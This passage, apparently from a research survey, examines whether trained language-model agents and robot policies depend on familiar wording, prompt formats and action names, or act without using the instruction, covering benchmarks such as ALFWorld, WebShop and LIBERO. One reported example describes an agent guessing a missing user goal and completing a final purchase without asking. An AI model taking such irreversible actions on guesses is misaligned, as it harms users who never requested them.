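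The 42% agent's results match LLaRP's published figures on every test set, so the comparison appears to be with LLaRP itself. The base model, training method and action format all differ, and any of them could account for the gain.

Another comparison in the same study changes only the format of the actions. When the researchers replaced every action with an arbitrary code, such as "5 3" for "pick apple", overall success fell from 51% to 27%, and success on paraphrases fell from 47% to 24%. There were only two training runs, and results with the codes varied widely between them, but the gap is large. It suggests that an agent makes better use of its pretrained knowledge when its actions have meaningful names, even if training changes its weights.

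More recent work with the benchmark does not always test new wording. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) used only the set with familiar instructions in new houses and gave its agents text descriptions instead of images.

### Prompted agents on goals written by people

LLaRP's test instructions all came from templates. *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested several agents on 134 ALFWorld tasks in new rooms, first with the standard template goals and then with goals written by people.

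| Agent | Use of the language model | Template goals | Human-written goals | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | prompted | 91% | 78% | 13 points | 14% |
| EMMA | frozen during training | 82% | 68% | 14 points | 17% |
| GPT-BUTLER | fine-tuned | 69% | 31% | 38 points | 55% |
| ReAct | prompted | 54% | 37% | 17 points | 31% |
| InstructBLIP | trained on recorded demonstrations | 22% | 1% | 21 points | 95% |

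The prompted agents kept more of their success than the fine-tuned GPT-BUTLER when human-written goals replaced template goals. GPT-BUTLER led ReAct by 15 points with template goals but trailed it by 6 with human-written ones. This fits the view that task training makes an agent depend on familiar wording, while a frozen model stays flexible. But GPT-BUTLER is a version of GPT-2, an early and weak language model, so the difference may come from the underlying models rather than from fine-tuning.

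Reflexion also had the advantage of learning from failed attempts. In ReAct, a language model writes out its reasoning between actions. Reflexion adds notes on what went wrong and uses them when it tries the task again, so an agent that misreads an unusual phrase can correct itself on a later attempt. ReAct has no such notes, and its success rate fell by almost a third. Reflexion's 78% is impressive, but it reflects recovery from mistakes as well as understanding of the goal.

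Yang and colleagues built EMMA, an agent that works from images. They took its vision network and language model from InstructBLIP and kept both frozen, training only a single layer between them. As EMMA acted, a prompted expert, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, received a text description of each scene from the simulator, and training made EMMA's choices more like the expert's.

EMMA and InstructBLIP started from the same pretrained language model, but EMMA kept most of its success on human-written goals while InstructBLIP lost nearly all of its own. The language model's knowledge of language can't explain that difference on its own. Yang and colleagues credit the expert that EMMA imitated, and believe EMMA acquired the expert's ability to generalise.

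### Frozen and unfrozen robot models

Researchers have since directly compared frozen and unfrozen pretrained models within vision-language-action models (VLAs). In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) added a new network for controlling movement to a pretrained vision-language model. When they froze the pretrained model and trained only the new network, performance was 0%. Their tests included putting kitchen items in a drawer and folding shirts. They attribute the failure to the lack of robot data in pretraining, which left the frozen model without the information needed for precise movement.

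Training everything together weakened the pretrained model's ability to follow instructions, because the movement network starts from random weights and its training signal flowed back into the pretrained model. In one example, researchers told π₀, a VLA trained this way, to put a spoon in a bin, and it grasped a piece of trash instead.

Their solution, knowledge insulation, lets the pretrained model learn but blocks the signal from the movement network. The pretrained model learns to predict movements as a sequence of symbols, much like text, while still practising on ordinary images and captions. This version followed instructions better than π₀ and performed best in the researchers' real-world trials. Practice on images and captions was particularly important when the instruction named an object the robot had not seen in training. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes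 the method as applicable to the main designs for producing robot movements.

In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) froze different parts of two VLAs and measured their success in simulation, one on the SimplerEnv tasks and the other on LIBERO-90.

| Part kept frozen | SimplerEnv, familiar conditions | SimplerEnv, new conditions | LIBERO-90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 8.9% | 83% |
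| Vision | 20.0% | 15.0% | 92% |
| Language | 0.0% | 1.2% | 29% |
| Vision and language | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19% |

Although freezing the vision component of these VLAs helped, freezing their language layers severely hurt performance. The language layers also help produce the robot's movements, so freezing them prevents the robot from learning to act. The new conditions changed the objects and the scene's appearance, so the results don't show how freezing affects understanding of paraphrases.

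Freezing only the early language layers raised success on LIBERO-90 to 91% but reduced it to zero on SimplerEnv under familiar conditions. Huang and colleagues conclude that freezing alone "is not a reliable path to generalization". They propose limiting how far each weight can move from its pretrained value, with tight limits for vision and looser ones for the later language layers.

Some frozen models fail because of how the rest of the robot connects to them. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) reports that another system, OpenVLA-OFT, stopped working when its vision-language model was frozen. The paper traces the fault to a set of extra inputs that start at zero and stay untrained when the model is frozen. VLA-Adapter keeps training its similar inputs, so they can learn to draw useful information from the frozen model.

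A developer can avoid part of this conflict by using separate networks for language and movement. ParaVLA, the robot policy in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, encodes each instruction once with T5-large, an older Google language model. T5's weights stay fixed during training, while other parts of the policy learn to move the robot. The policy keeps a separate vector for each word or piece of a word, which preserves more detail than the single summary vector in the Flan-T5 agent.

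Developers can also leave a much stronger model untouched and prompt it to control the robot directly. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an early evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in this role. The model received camera views, the robot's state and a recipe for the task, and chose where to move the arm at each turn. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 trials across 42 tasks, far more than two other language models in the same role. Because it had a recipe for every task, its failures probably came more from difficulty controlling the arm than from difficulty understanding the words.

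## The case that training ties an agent to the wording it saw

Training on a task rewards an agent for whatever leads to success, including habits that depend on the exact wording of its prompts. Suppose every training prompt gives "go to" as the command for moving. The agent can learn to read the list of permitted commands, or it can learn to write "go to" without checking the list. Both habits earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first, and the difference appears only when someone renames the command. On this view, training raises an agent's score steeply on familiar text, but only part of the gain carries over to rephrased text.

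The trained agents in this section are frozen only at test time.

### User wording, prompt format and interface

Researchers have tested this view by changing different parts of what an agent reads:

- User wording is the request itself, for example "put a novel in the sidetable" instead of "put a book in the sidetable".
- Prompt format is the layout of the whole prompt, such as whether the goal comes before or after the list of actions, and whether tags or line breaks separate them.
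- The interface is the names and formats of the actions, for example "navigate to desk 1" instead of "go to desk 1".

Most of the evidence for this view comes from changes to the format or the interface, which developers choose and can keep fixed. How far it applies to requests that users word themselves is a separate question.

### Renamed actions and French instructions

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, GLAM, uses reinforcement learning to train a whole language model as an agent. They applied it to a 780-million-weight version of Flan-T5 in BabyAI-Text, a simulated room of coloured boxes, balls, keys and doors. The agent reads descriptions such as "a yellow box 2 steps left and 1 step forward" and chooses among six commands, including "turn left", "go forward"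 and "pick up".

The agent chooses a command a according to how probable the language model finds its words:

ℓ(a) = Σⱼ log P(wⱼ | prompt, earlier words of a)

P(a) = exp(ℓ(a)) / Σ_b exp(ℓ(b))

Here wⱼ is the j-th word, or piece of a word, in the command, and the second sum covers all permitted commands b. Training therefore makes particular strings of words more probable in particular situations. If "move ahead" replaces "go forward", the agent has to score a string that training never directly rewarded.

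After about 600,000 training steps, the agent succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts at a mixture of five kinds of task. When Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms, its success rate fell to 12%. They suspect that the agent had overfitted to the original command names, learning details of its training examples that did not hold elsewhere. Flan-T5 without this training succeeded only 1% of the time with the same synonyms, so a little of what the agent learned did carry over.

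The researchers also translated the whole environment into French and tested the agent on its simplest task, going to an object. It succeeded in 2% of attempts, compared with 30% for an agent that chose commands at random. The trained agent may have done worse because it kept repeating a useless command, while random movement sometimes reaches the right object. Flan-T5 had encountered several languages in pretraining and could translate simple sentences. But the goal, the observations and the commands all changed at once, so it is unclear which change caused the failure.

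New object names caused far less trouble. Nouns absent from the training tasks, such as "tree", had no effect, and invented names such as "faze dax" reduced success by only 13%. These names appeared in both the goal and the observations, so the agent could match them without knowing what they meant. It can't do this when a user asks for a "novel" and the object is labeled "book".

### Agents trained on one prompt format

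Several of the same researchers then tested the layout of the prompt. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, wrote four formats that each present the goal, the permitted actions, the current observation and the objects the agent is carrying:

- The first separates these parts with line breaks.
- The second puts the same parts in a different order.
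- The third encloses each part in tags, much like a computer file.
- The fourth turns everything into running prose and adds a short introduction.

The paper defines prompt overfitting as earning a significantly lower expected reward with some other prompt format than with the one used in training, even though a perfect agent could earn the same reward with either. Its tests used BabyAI-Text and TWC, a text game about tidying a house.

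Small Flan-T5 models trained on the first format succeeded in more than 90% of TWC attempts with that format, while untrained versions reached 45% at most. The trained models' success rates fell by up to about 30% on other formats, with the largest drops on the prose format in TWC and the tagged format in BabyAI-Text. Larger models had the same weakness. The table gives the TWC success rates of two models trained only on the first format.

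| Model | Line breaks (trained) | Different order | Tags | Prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 90% | 72% | 75% | 79% |
| Flan-T5, 2.7 billion weights | 93% | 89% | 84% | 74% |

Reordering the parts of the prompt lowered LLaMA's score by 18 percentage points, although the wording barely changed. An unfamiliar format could also slow an agent down without making it fail. In one example with the tagged format, the agent alternated between two actions four times before it made progress.

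Aissi and colleagues looked for the cause in the vectors that the 780-million-weight Flan-T5 computes from its prompts. After training, the vectors for two different situations in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.997, while those for the same situation in two different formats had a similarity of only 0.458. The vectors therefore depended more on a prompt's format than on its content. The figures before training were almost the same, 0.998 and 0.469, so the model was already sensitive to format. Training taught the agent to act well in one format but left the separation between formats in place.

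### Training an agent to disregard the format

One remedy is to train the agent on all four formats. This made its success more even, but it no longer reached the peak it had with a single format.

Aissi and colleagues preferred to add a contrastive loss, a penalty that makes the model give similar vectors to the same situation in different formats. Let zᵢ(s) be the model's vector for situation s in format i, and let s′ be a different situation. For formats i and j, the penalty is the average of

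max(0, ‖zᵢ(s) − zⱼ(s)‖² − ‖zᵢ(s) − zᵢ(s′)‖² + 1)

The first squared distance is between the model's vectors for one situation in two formats, and the second is between its vectors for two situations in one format. If the first is 4 and the second is 1, the penalty is 4 − 1 + 1 = 4, so training changes the model's vectors. If the first is 1 and the second is 4, the calculation gives 1 − 4 + 1 = −2, and the penalty is 0. The penalty is 0 only when changing the format moves the vector less than changing the situation does, by at least 1 in squared distance.

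The full training loss is

L = L_RL + (α / n²) Σᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, Cᵢⱼ is the penalty for formats i and j, n is the number of formats and α sets the penalty's weight. The agent acted and earned rewards only in the first format, but the penalty used all four.

With this loss, the similarity between the same situation in different formats rose to 0.812. In one comparison, an agent trained this way succeeded in 97%, 91%, 95% and 93% of attempts on the four formats. On a fifth format, which neither the penalty nor the rewards had used, the researchers' three models reached 92%, 86% and 76%, compared with 77%, 80% and 66% for the same models trained by trial and error on all four formats.

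The agents also got better at answering questions about the game. Their accuracy at counting the objects in a place was 9% without training, 13% after training on one format, 25% after training on all four, and 52% with the contrastive loss.

Even with this method, GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, did worse with the prose format in BabyAI-Text. Developers must also supply the alternative formats in advance. They could pair a request with its paraphrases in the same way, but Aissi and colleagues varied the format and barely changed the goal's wording.

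### Renaming an agent's tools

Many developers train agents by imitation instead. They have a stronger model carry out tasks, then fine-tune a smaller model on recordings of the stronger model's successful runs. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PIPE, which checks whether such agents understand their tools or have memorised the names. PIPE replaces the action names with synonyms or meaningless symbols. The tasks, the effects of the actions and the written description of each action stay the same, so the prompt still contains all the information the agent needs.

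Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments from the benchmarks AgentBench and AgentGym. Some of the largest drops came in AgentBench's version of WebShop, a simulated online shop that scores an agent on how well its chosen product fits the request. The AgentLM agents are versions of Meta's LLaMA 2 fine-tuned on recorded runs from AgentBench. The GPT models had no such fine-tuning.

| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
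|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

AgentLM-14b had the highest score with the original names and lost almost all of it with synonyms. GPT-4o-mini lost 4 points with synonyms, and GPT-3.5 improved. In most environments, the untrained models' scores changed little, or some rose and others fell, so the new names did not generally make the tasks harder.

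GPT-5-mini is an exception. It coped with synonyms, but its score fell from 34.2 to 1.3 when symbols replaced them, even though the prompt still described what each symbol did. A collapse under symbols therefore does not prove that imitation training is the cause. The GPT models also differ from AgentLM in much more than this training, so the table is weak evidence of the training's effect.

Gu and colleagues make a cleaner comparison by testing the same models before and after fine-tuning on AgentGym's recorded runs. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B in three environments. SciWorld is a text-based simulation of science experiments.

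| Environment | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 46.0 → 51.0 | 47.0 → 36.5 | 52.0 → 37.5 |
| SciWorld | 60.1 → 86.2 | 55.3 → 67.1 | 50.8 → 59.5 |
| WebShop | 10.8 → 86.4 | 13.3 → 80.4 | 14.6 → 84.7 |

In ALFWorld, training improved the agent by 5 points with the original names but made it 10.5 points worse with synonyms. This is the clearest support for the view that training ties an agent to the wording it saw, because before training the same model had handled the synonyms well. In SciWorld, less than half of the improvement carried over to synonyms, while in WebShop about nine-tenths did.

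AgentLM's performance collapsed on the same benchmark, WebShop. AgentLM and Qwen3-8B started from different models and learned from different recordings, and either difference could explain why their results differ. Imitation training evidently doesn't always make an agent depend on one set of names.

When trained agents failed, they often kept using the old command names. In one WebShop run, "press" had replaced "click", but the agent kept writing "click" even after error messages gave the correct command. In ALFWorld, an agent kept writing "go to" when the only valid form was "navigate to". Untrained models almost never did this in either environment, except for one small model in WebShop.

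Agents were more robust in environments with few actions and many training examples. The database environment SQLGym has a single action format, which leaves an agent little to confuse. ALFWorld and SciWorld have many more actions, and Gu and colleagues suggest that when examples are limited, memorising action names is easier than learning what each action does. They propose breaking long recordings into simpler ones that each focus on a particular tool. Their explanation still needs a direct test, because the environments they compared also differ in other ways.

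The amount of training also affects how much an agent depends on familiar names. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes through the AgentLM training data and tested it after each pass. On database tasks, early training raised the score with the original names but lowered it with new ones. Later training recovered much of the loss. A developer who tracked only the score with the original names could have stopped training while the agent still depended heavily on them. More training does not always fix the problem, however. In SciWorld, scores with new names stayed below those with the original names throughout.

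### Measuring a preference for familiar names

Gu and colleagues also wanted to know which name an agent would choose if both worked. They gave each action its original name and a synonym, listed both in the prompt and counted how often the agent used each. Their metric, Interface Reliance, is

IR = exp( (1/K) Σₖ log( (nₖ,orig + α) / (nₖ,syn + α) ) )

K is the number of tasks, nₖ,orig and nₖ,syn are the numbers of times the agent used original names and synonyms in task k, and α is a constant, set to 1, that prevents division by zero. The formula takes the geometric mean of the tasks' ratios. If an agent uses original names seven times and synonyms once in one task, the ratio is (7 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 4. If it uses each once in a second task, the ratio is 1, and the IR for the two tasks is √(4 × 1) = 2. Agents may favour whichever names come first, so the researchers ran every test in both orders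 and averaged the counts.

An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and a higher IR means a preference for the original names. In AgentBench's version of ALFWorld, the mid-sized AgentLM scored 15.5, while untrained GPT-3.5 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.96 and 1.23. In AgentGym's SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's IR from 0.53 to 2.65, changing a preference for the synonyms into one for the original names.

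But the metric misses some failures. The mid-sized AgentLM scored exactly 1.00 on WebShop, even though renaming the actions had destroyed its performance there. IR measures which of two available names an agent prefers, which is different from whether it can manage without the familiar one. The formula also gives 1 when an agent uses neither name, so a low IR is reassuring only if the agent is completing its tasks.

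### Training on more varied environments

Another remedy is to vary the training environments so much that memorising any one set of names doesn't help. Fu, He and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRefine*, had GPT-4o invent settings, tasks and actions from descriptions of many kinds of people. GPT-4o then played both the game master and the player, making mistakes and correcting them. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-3-8B on 32,000 of these runs. The mistakes stayed in the history the model read, but the training loss excluded them, so the model learned to imitate only the correct steps.

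AgentRefine was not trained on ALFWorld. The paper compares it with two agents that were, Agent-FLAN and AgentGym (also the name of a benchmark). The table gives success rates on 134 ALFWorld tasks after small changes to the interface.

| Agent | Original | "clean … with" → "clean … using" | "go to" → "move to" | "take … from …" → "from … take …" | "book 1" → "book1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 22.4% | 23.1% | 24.6% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
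| AgentGym | 61.9% | 29.1% | 49.2% | 32.8% | 38.8% |
| Agent-FLAN | 67.2% | 21.6% | 51.4% | 27.6% | 52.2% |
| AgentRefine | 44.8% | 50.0% | 51.5% | 54.5% | 45.5% |

The first change, which also affected heating and cooling, replaced one preposition and lowered Agent-FLAN's score by 45.6 points. Across the four changes, AgentGym's success rate fell by an average of 24 points and Agent-FLAN's by 29, while AgentRefine's rose by about 6. Fu and colleagues' published averages also include the original score and a fifth test, in which they reworded nothing but retrained the agents without data from the test environments. In that test, removing 672 of Agent-FLAN's 34,440 training examples reduced its success rate on ALFWorld from 67.2% to 1.5%.

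Practice at correcting mistakes made little difference to AgentRefine's average success rate in Fu and colleagues' own ablation, a test that removes one ingredient at a time, although they credit much of the agent's robustness to it. With 8,000 training examples, the average across the original and reworded interfaces was 48.5% with corrections in the data and 48.8% without them. Halving the data to 4,000 examples did far more harm, and success fell to 13.4% when the space was removed from names such as "book 1".

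Corrections did raise success on unfamiliar tasks, from 11.7% to 21.7% on a set of planning problems and from 30.4% to 37.1% on BabyAI. Practice at recovering from errors seems to help agents handle unfamiliar tasks more than it helps them handle new names.

AgentRefine wasn't trained on ALFWorld's wording, so its stability doesn't prove that its training method would keep an agent stable if it had been. It also scored 22.4 points lower than Agent-FLAN with the original names. A developer whose interface will never change could reasonably prefer Agent-FLAN for ALFWorld.

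### What this implies for users' requests

When an interface test such as PIPE renames an agent's actions, the prompt lists and describes the new names. A user who asks for a "novel" does not explain that this means the object labelled "book". An agent can therefore pass PIPE and still fail when a request uses a synonym. GiGPO-7B usually failed on such requests in Kim and colleagues' ALFWorld tests.

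Interface tests are harder than paraphrase tests in another respect. When "press" replaces "click", an agent must write the new word every time it uses that action, and reverting to the old one can ruin the whole attempt. When a request is paraphrased, the correct actions stay the same as in training. Large drops in performance on renamed actions may therefore exaggerate how much an agent depends on the user's wording. Format tests are also indirect evidence, since they mostly rearrange the text around the request. An agent that relies less on the task description after training could even appear more robust to paraphrase.

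In Kim and colleagues' results, GiGPO-7B led Qwen2.5-7B, a prompted model of the same family and size, by 41.8 points on the original ALFWorld instructions and by 32.8 on paraphrases, so about 78% of the gain carried over. Training widened the performance gap between familiar and new wording, as this view predicts, but it still made the agent much better at requests in wording it had not been trained on.

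## The case that agents often act without using the instruction

On this view, agents often choose their next action from the scene or their own recent steps, without using the instruction. They seem robust to paraphrase, but they fail when the user's goal changes and the scene stays the same. The most informative tests therefore change only the goal.

### Replacing the task with "xxxx"

Liu and colleagues took 400 moments from the middle of recorded runs: 150 from ALFWorld, 150 from ScienceWorld and 100 from WebShop. They replaced every copy of the task instruction with "xxxx" and left the agent's earlier actions, the current observation and the available actions unchanged. The prompt asked for reasoning, then either an action or a question for the user. Five models each responded ten times to every moment. The researchers only prompted the models and did not train them on the tasks.

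OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. In the rest, it asked what the task was.

The researchers then separated moments that suggested a next step from those that left a choice open. If an agent has picked up a cellphone and reached a closed safe, the obvious next step is to open the safe, but if it has only picked up the cellphone, it still has to choose where to go. The table gives the share of responses in which each model acted.

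| Model | ALFWorld: step suggested | ALFWorld: choice open | ScienceWorld: step suggested | ScienceWorld: choice open | WebShop: step suggested | WebShop: choice open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.7% | 28.9% | 60.2% | 1.8% | 100% | 89.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.7% | 14.3% | 58.4% | 13.9% | 99.8% | 92.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.3% | 58.3% | 95.8% | 87.5% | 98.0% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% | 76.9% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
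| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 95.4% | 95.8% | 92.1% | 96.4% | 87.8% |

In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol and DeepSeek's model usually asked for the task when they faced an open choice. Qwen3-8B acted almost every time in all three environments.

GPT-5.6-Sol's overall rate of 81.3% in ALFWorld therefore depends heavily on the sample. Of the 150 moments, 104 suggested a next step, 35 left a choice open, and 11 were unclear. More open choices would have lowered the rate. Liu and colleagues adjusted the ALFWorld and ScienceWorld groups after human review but fixed the WebShop groups before running any model, so the WebShop contrast is better controlled, though much smaller.

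### When acting without a task is a mistake

Some actions make sense even without the instruction. Opening a safe, for example, does little harm and may be useful for several goals. The history also contains clues about the task, because the earlier actions came from an agent that knew it.

Liu and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.4, judge whether actions depended on the missing details, and reported the results for responses that acknowledged the task was missing. For Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, 48.3% of these actions depended on the missing details. The rest were reasonable steps for several goals or ways to gather information. In WebShop, the share that depended on the missing details was at least 99% for every model except GPT-5.6-Sol.

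In one WebShop example, Qwen3.5-Plus had just selected grey on a page selling curtains. It then wrote that the user's goal was not stated and that grey must have been part of the request, and it bought the curtains. The guess was plausible, but the purchase was final and asking the user first would have taken little effort.

Another experiment tested agents over whole episodes with parts of the instructions removed. In ALFWorld, "Put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", and some ScienceWorld tasks no longer specified which box went with which result. Agents could ask about the missing requirement and receive the full task, but in 82.2% of 2,250 episodes they never did.

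Whether the failure to ask mattered depended on how the task was damaged. In ALFWorld, where damaged tasks such as "Kettle shelf" were still clear enough, GPT-5.6-Sol never asked a question and succeeded in 90.0% of episodes, compared with 94.7% with the full task. In ScienceWorld, its success rate fell from 84.0% with the full task to 52.0% with the damaged one. In 62 ScienceWorld episodes, it succeeded with the full task but failed with the damaged one, and it had not asked a question in 59 of those failures.

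### How training changes an agent's response to a new task

Liu and colleagues suggest that imitation training encourages agents to act without using the instruction. If a recorded agent chooses a product's colour and size and then buys it, a model can predict the purchase by checking the product against the request, or by learning that purchases usually follow such choices. Both methods reduce the training loss.

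The researchers fine-tuned seven open models with 3 to 32 billion weights on recorded runs with complete task descriptions, and froze them only for testing. They then gave the models 458 situations from recorded runs, each with a new task that made the recorded next action wrong. For example, the recorded agent selects blue, but the task now asks for red. They replayed each situation in the simulator to confirm that the new goal was achievable, and counted how often the models repeated the old action.

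| Model | ALFWorld, before → after training | ScienceWorld, before → after | WebShop, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% → 14.3% | 0.6% → 6.6% | 7.4% → 12.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.0% → 18.9% | 1.0% → 9.1% | 6.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6% → 42.9% | 0.0% → 16.3% | 0.1% → 19.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 6.0% → 55.0% | 2.2% → 33.1% | 4.9% → 22.9% |

The rate rose in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. Part of the rise may come from models learning the answer format, because an untrained model that answers in an unusable format can't repeat the old action. But the rate was also higher after 800 training updates than after 20 in the same 20 combinations, so learning the format is unlikely to explain the whole rise.

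The trained models still used the task to some extent. Qwen3-8B took an action other than the old one in about 86% of its ALFWorld responses, although some of those actions were probably wrong too.

Making an agent state its task before acting does not always make the agent follow it. Liu and colleagues collected demonstrations in which GPT-5.4 stated its task before every action, and trained Qwen3-8B on them. The model still repeated old actions more often as training went on. In one case, it correctly wrote "put two cellphone in safe" and then put the cellphone it was holding in a drawer, although it could have gone to the safe. The test measured only the next action, so the model could still have retrieved the phone afterwards.

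Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on Qwen3-4B, the only model the researchers trained this way. Its rate of repeating the old action rose from 1.4% to 12.6% in ALFWorld and from 10.0% to 34.8% in WebShop.

### What attention weights show

Liu and colleagues also looked inside the models. As a language model processes each word, it combines information from earlier words, and its attention weights determine how much each earlier word contributes. The researchers averaged the weights that connect words in the response to words in the task description:

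T = average of α(q, k) over all response words q, task words k, layers and attention heads

Here α(q, k) is the weight that q gives to k, and the heads are parallel units that each compute their own weights. The models processed the same 500 prompts and responses per environment at every stage, so only changes in the models could alter T. During fine-tuning, attention to the task generally fell and attention to the current observation rose.

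These measurements are weak evidence about whether an agent uses the task description. An attention weight doesn't measure how much the information changes the answer. Information can also travel indirectly, because words after the task description may already carry its meaning. A trained model might also need less attention to extract the goal. Liu and colleagues give the indirect route as their reason for testing new tasks. Those tests are more convincing because they show how behaviour responds to a change in the goal.

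### A loss that penalises ignoring the task

The researchers' remedy, Task-Perturbed Negative Log-Likelihood (TPNLL), adds a penalty during fine-tuning when a response becomes too predictable under the wrong task. It works as follows:

1. Take a recorded response, its task and the rest of the prompt.
2. Replace the task with a different one, chosen from the ten most similarly worded tasks in the training set. Leave the response and the rest of the prompt unchanged.
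3. Compute L_src, the average negative log-likelihood of the response under the original task. It is low when the model finds the response predictable.
4. Compute L_rep in the same way under the replacement task.
5. Divide to get the ratio ρ = L_rep / (L_src + 0.00001). A ratio above 1 means that the response is less predictable under the wrong task.
6. Compute the same ratio, ρ₀, with a copy of the model from before fine-tuning.
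7. Penalise the model if ρ has fallen below ρ₀.

The full loss is

L = L_SFT + 0.3 × average of max(0, log ρ₀ − log ρ)

where L_SFT is the ordinary imitation loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L_src is 2.0 and L_rep is 2.4 before training, which makes ρ₀ about 1.2. If training lowers both to 0.5, ρ is 1 and the penalty is 0.3 × log 1.2, or about 0.05. The model has learned to predict the response equally well whatever the task. If L_rep falls only to 0.7, ρ is 1.4 and there is no penalty.

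Liu and colleagues tested the trained agents on task types and product categories absent from training. Replacing ordinary fine-tuning with TPNLL raised average success across the three environments from 42.5% to 47.6% for Qwen3-8B, from 47.1% to 52.6% for Qwen3-14B, and from 36.8% to 40.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, with each figure averaged over three training runs. Qwen3-8B's gain was clearest in ScienceWorld, where success rose from 25.4% to 32.3% and varied little between runs. Its 4.5-point gain in ALFWorld was about as large as the variation between runs of ordinary fine-tuning.

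The choice of replacement task matters. When the researchers picked replacements at random, Qwen3-8B did only about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that a response may already be unlikely under an unrelated task, which leaves the model little to learn from the comparison.

These results concern behaviour generalisation. The new tasks used each environment's standard wording, so they don't show whether TPNLL improves paraphrase robustness.

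### Robots that can succeed without instructions

The robot policies in the remaining experiments learned from robot demonstrations, so the complete agents are frozen only at test time. People often record these demonstrations by repeating one task in a fixed scene, so a policy can infer the instruction from the scene. The instructions also vary little. *LangGap* (2026) cites an audit of training sets for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which found that fewer than 2% of instructions were linguistically unique.

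In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) use Bayes' rule to explain the consequence. For an action a, a scene v and an instruction ℓ,

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v)

If the instruction is always "open the cabinet" when the scene contains a cabinet, the scene alone determines the instruction. Both p(ℓ | a, v) and p(ℓ | v) are then close to 1, and the policy reduces to p(a | v), which doesn't depend on the instruction. A policy that ignores the instruction can therefore fit such data as well as one that understands the instruction.

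To test whether agents use the instruction, researchers trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) without instructions and compared it with the same design trained normally. They used two benchmarks: RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and SimplerEnv, which takes policies trained on recordings of real robots and tests them in simulated scenes that look different.

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
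|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2% | near 0% |

On RoboCasa, instructions raised the success rate by only 3.2 percentage points. LIBERO-Goal is different because its ten tasks share the same scene, so a policy without instructions has to guess which task to do. The policy's success rate of 9.8% is about what random guessing would produce.

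The normally trained policy scored 97.4% on LIBERO-Goal, which it could hardly have done without using the instructions. This limits what the experiment can show about agents. The small differences on the other LIBERO tasks mainly show that those tests don't require language.

A policy trained with instructions can also rely on the scene when it doesn't receive a useful instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something". A version of the VLA π₀ with the paper's steering method still succeeded in 96.2% of attempts on LIBERO-Object and 79.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, but only 5.4% on LIBERO-Goal.

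Lian and colleagues propose LangForce, a training method that rewards a policy when its internal representation of an action carries information about the instruction that the image alone does not provide. LangForce raised success on SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%, though about 2 points of that gain came from a change in the network's design rather than from the new training objective. In trials with a real robot arm and four kinds of vegetable, success rose from 59.2% to 80.8%. The researchers also recommend collecting more demonstrations in scenes that allow several tasks, so that a policy needs the instruction to choose between them.

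### Nonsense, blank and changed instructions

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that was normally told to put salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers typed "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx" instead, it made nearly the same movements. It also reached for the usual spot after they removed the dressing from the scene. These are individual examples and don't show how often robots behave this way.

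In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader set of tests. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on LIBERO-Object hardly changed when they left the instruction blank. When they changed both the instruction and the condition for success, for example from picking up alphabet soup to picking up tomato sauce in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero. Recordings showed robots carrying out the original task, including one that picked up the soup when told to pick up butter. The recordings rule out the possibility that the robots understood the new instruction but fumbled the object, something the low scores alone can't do.

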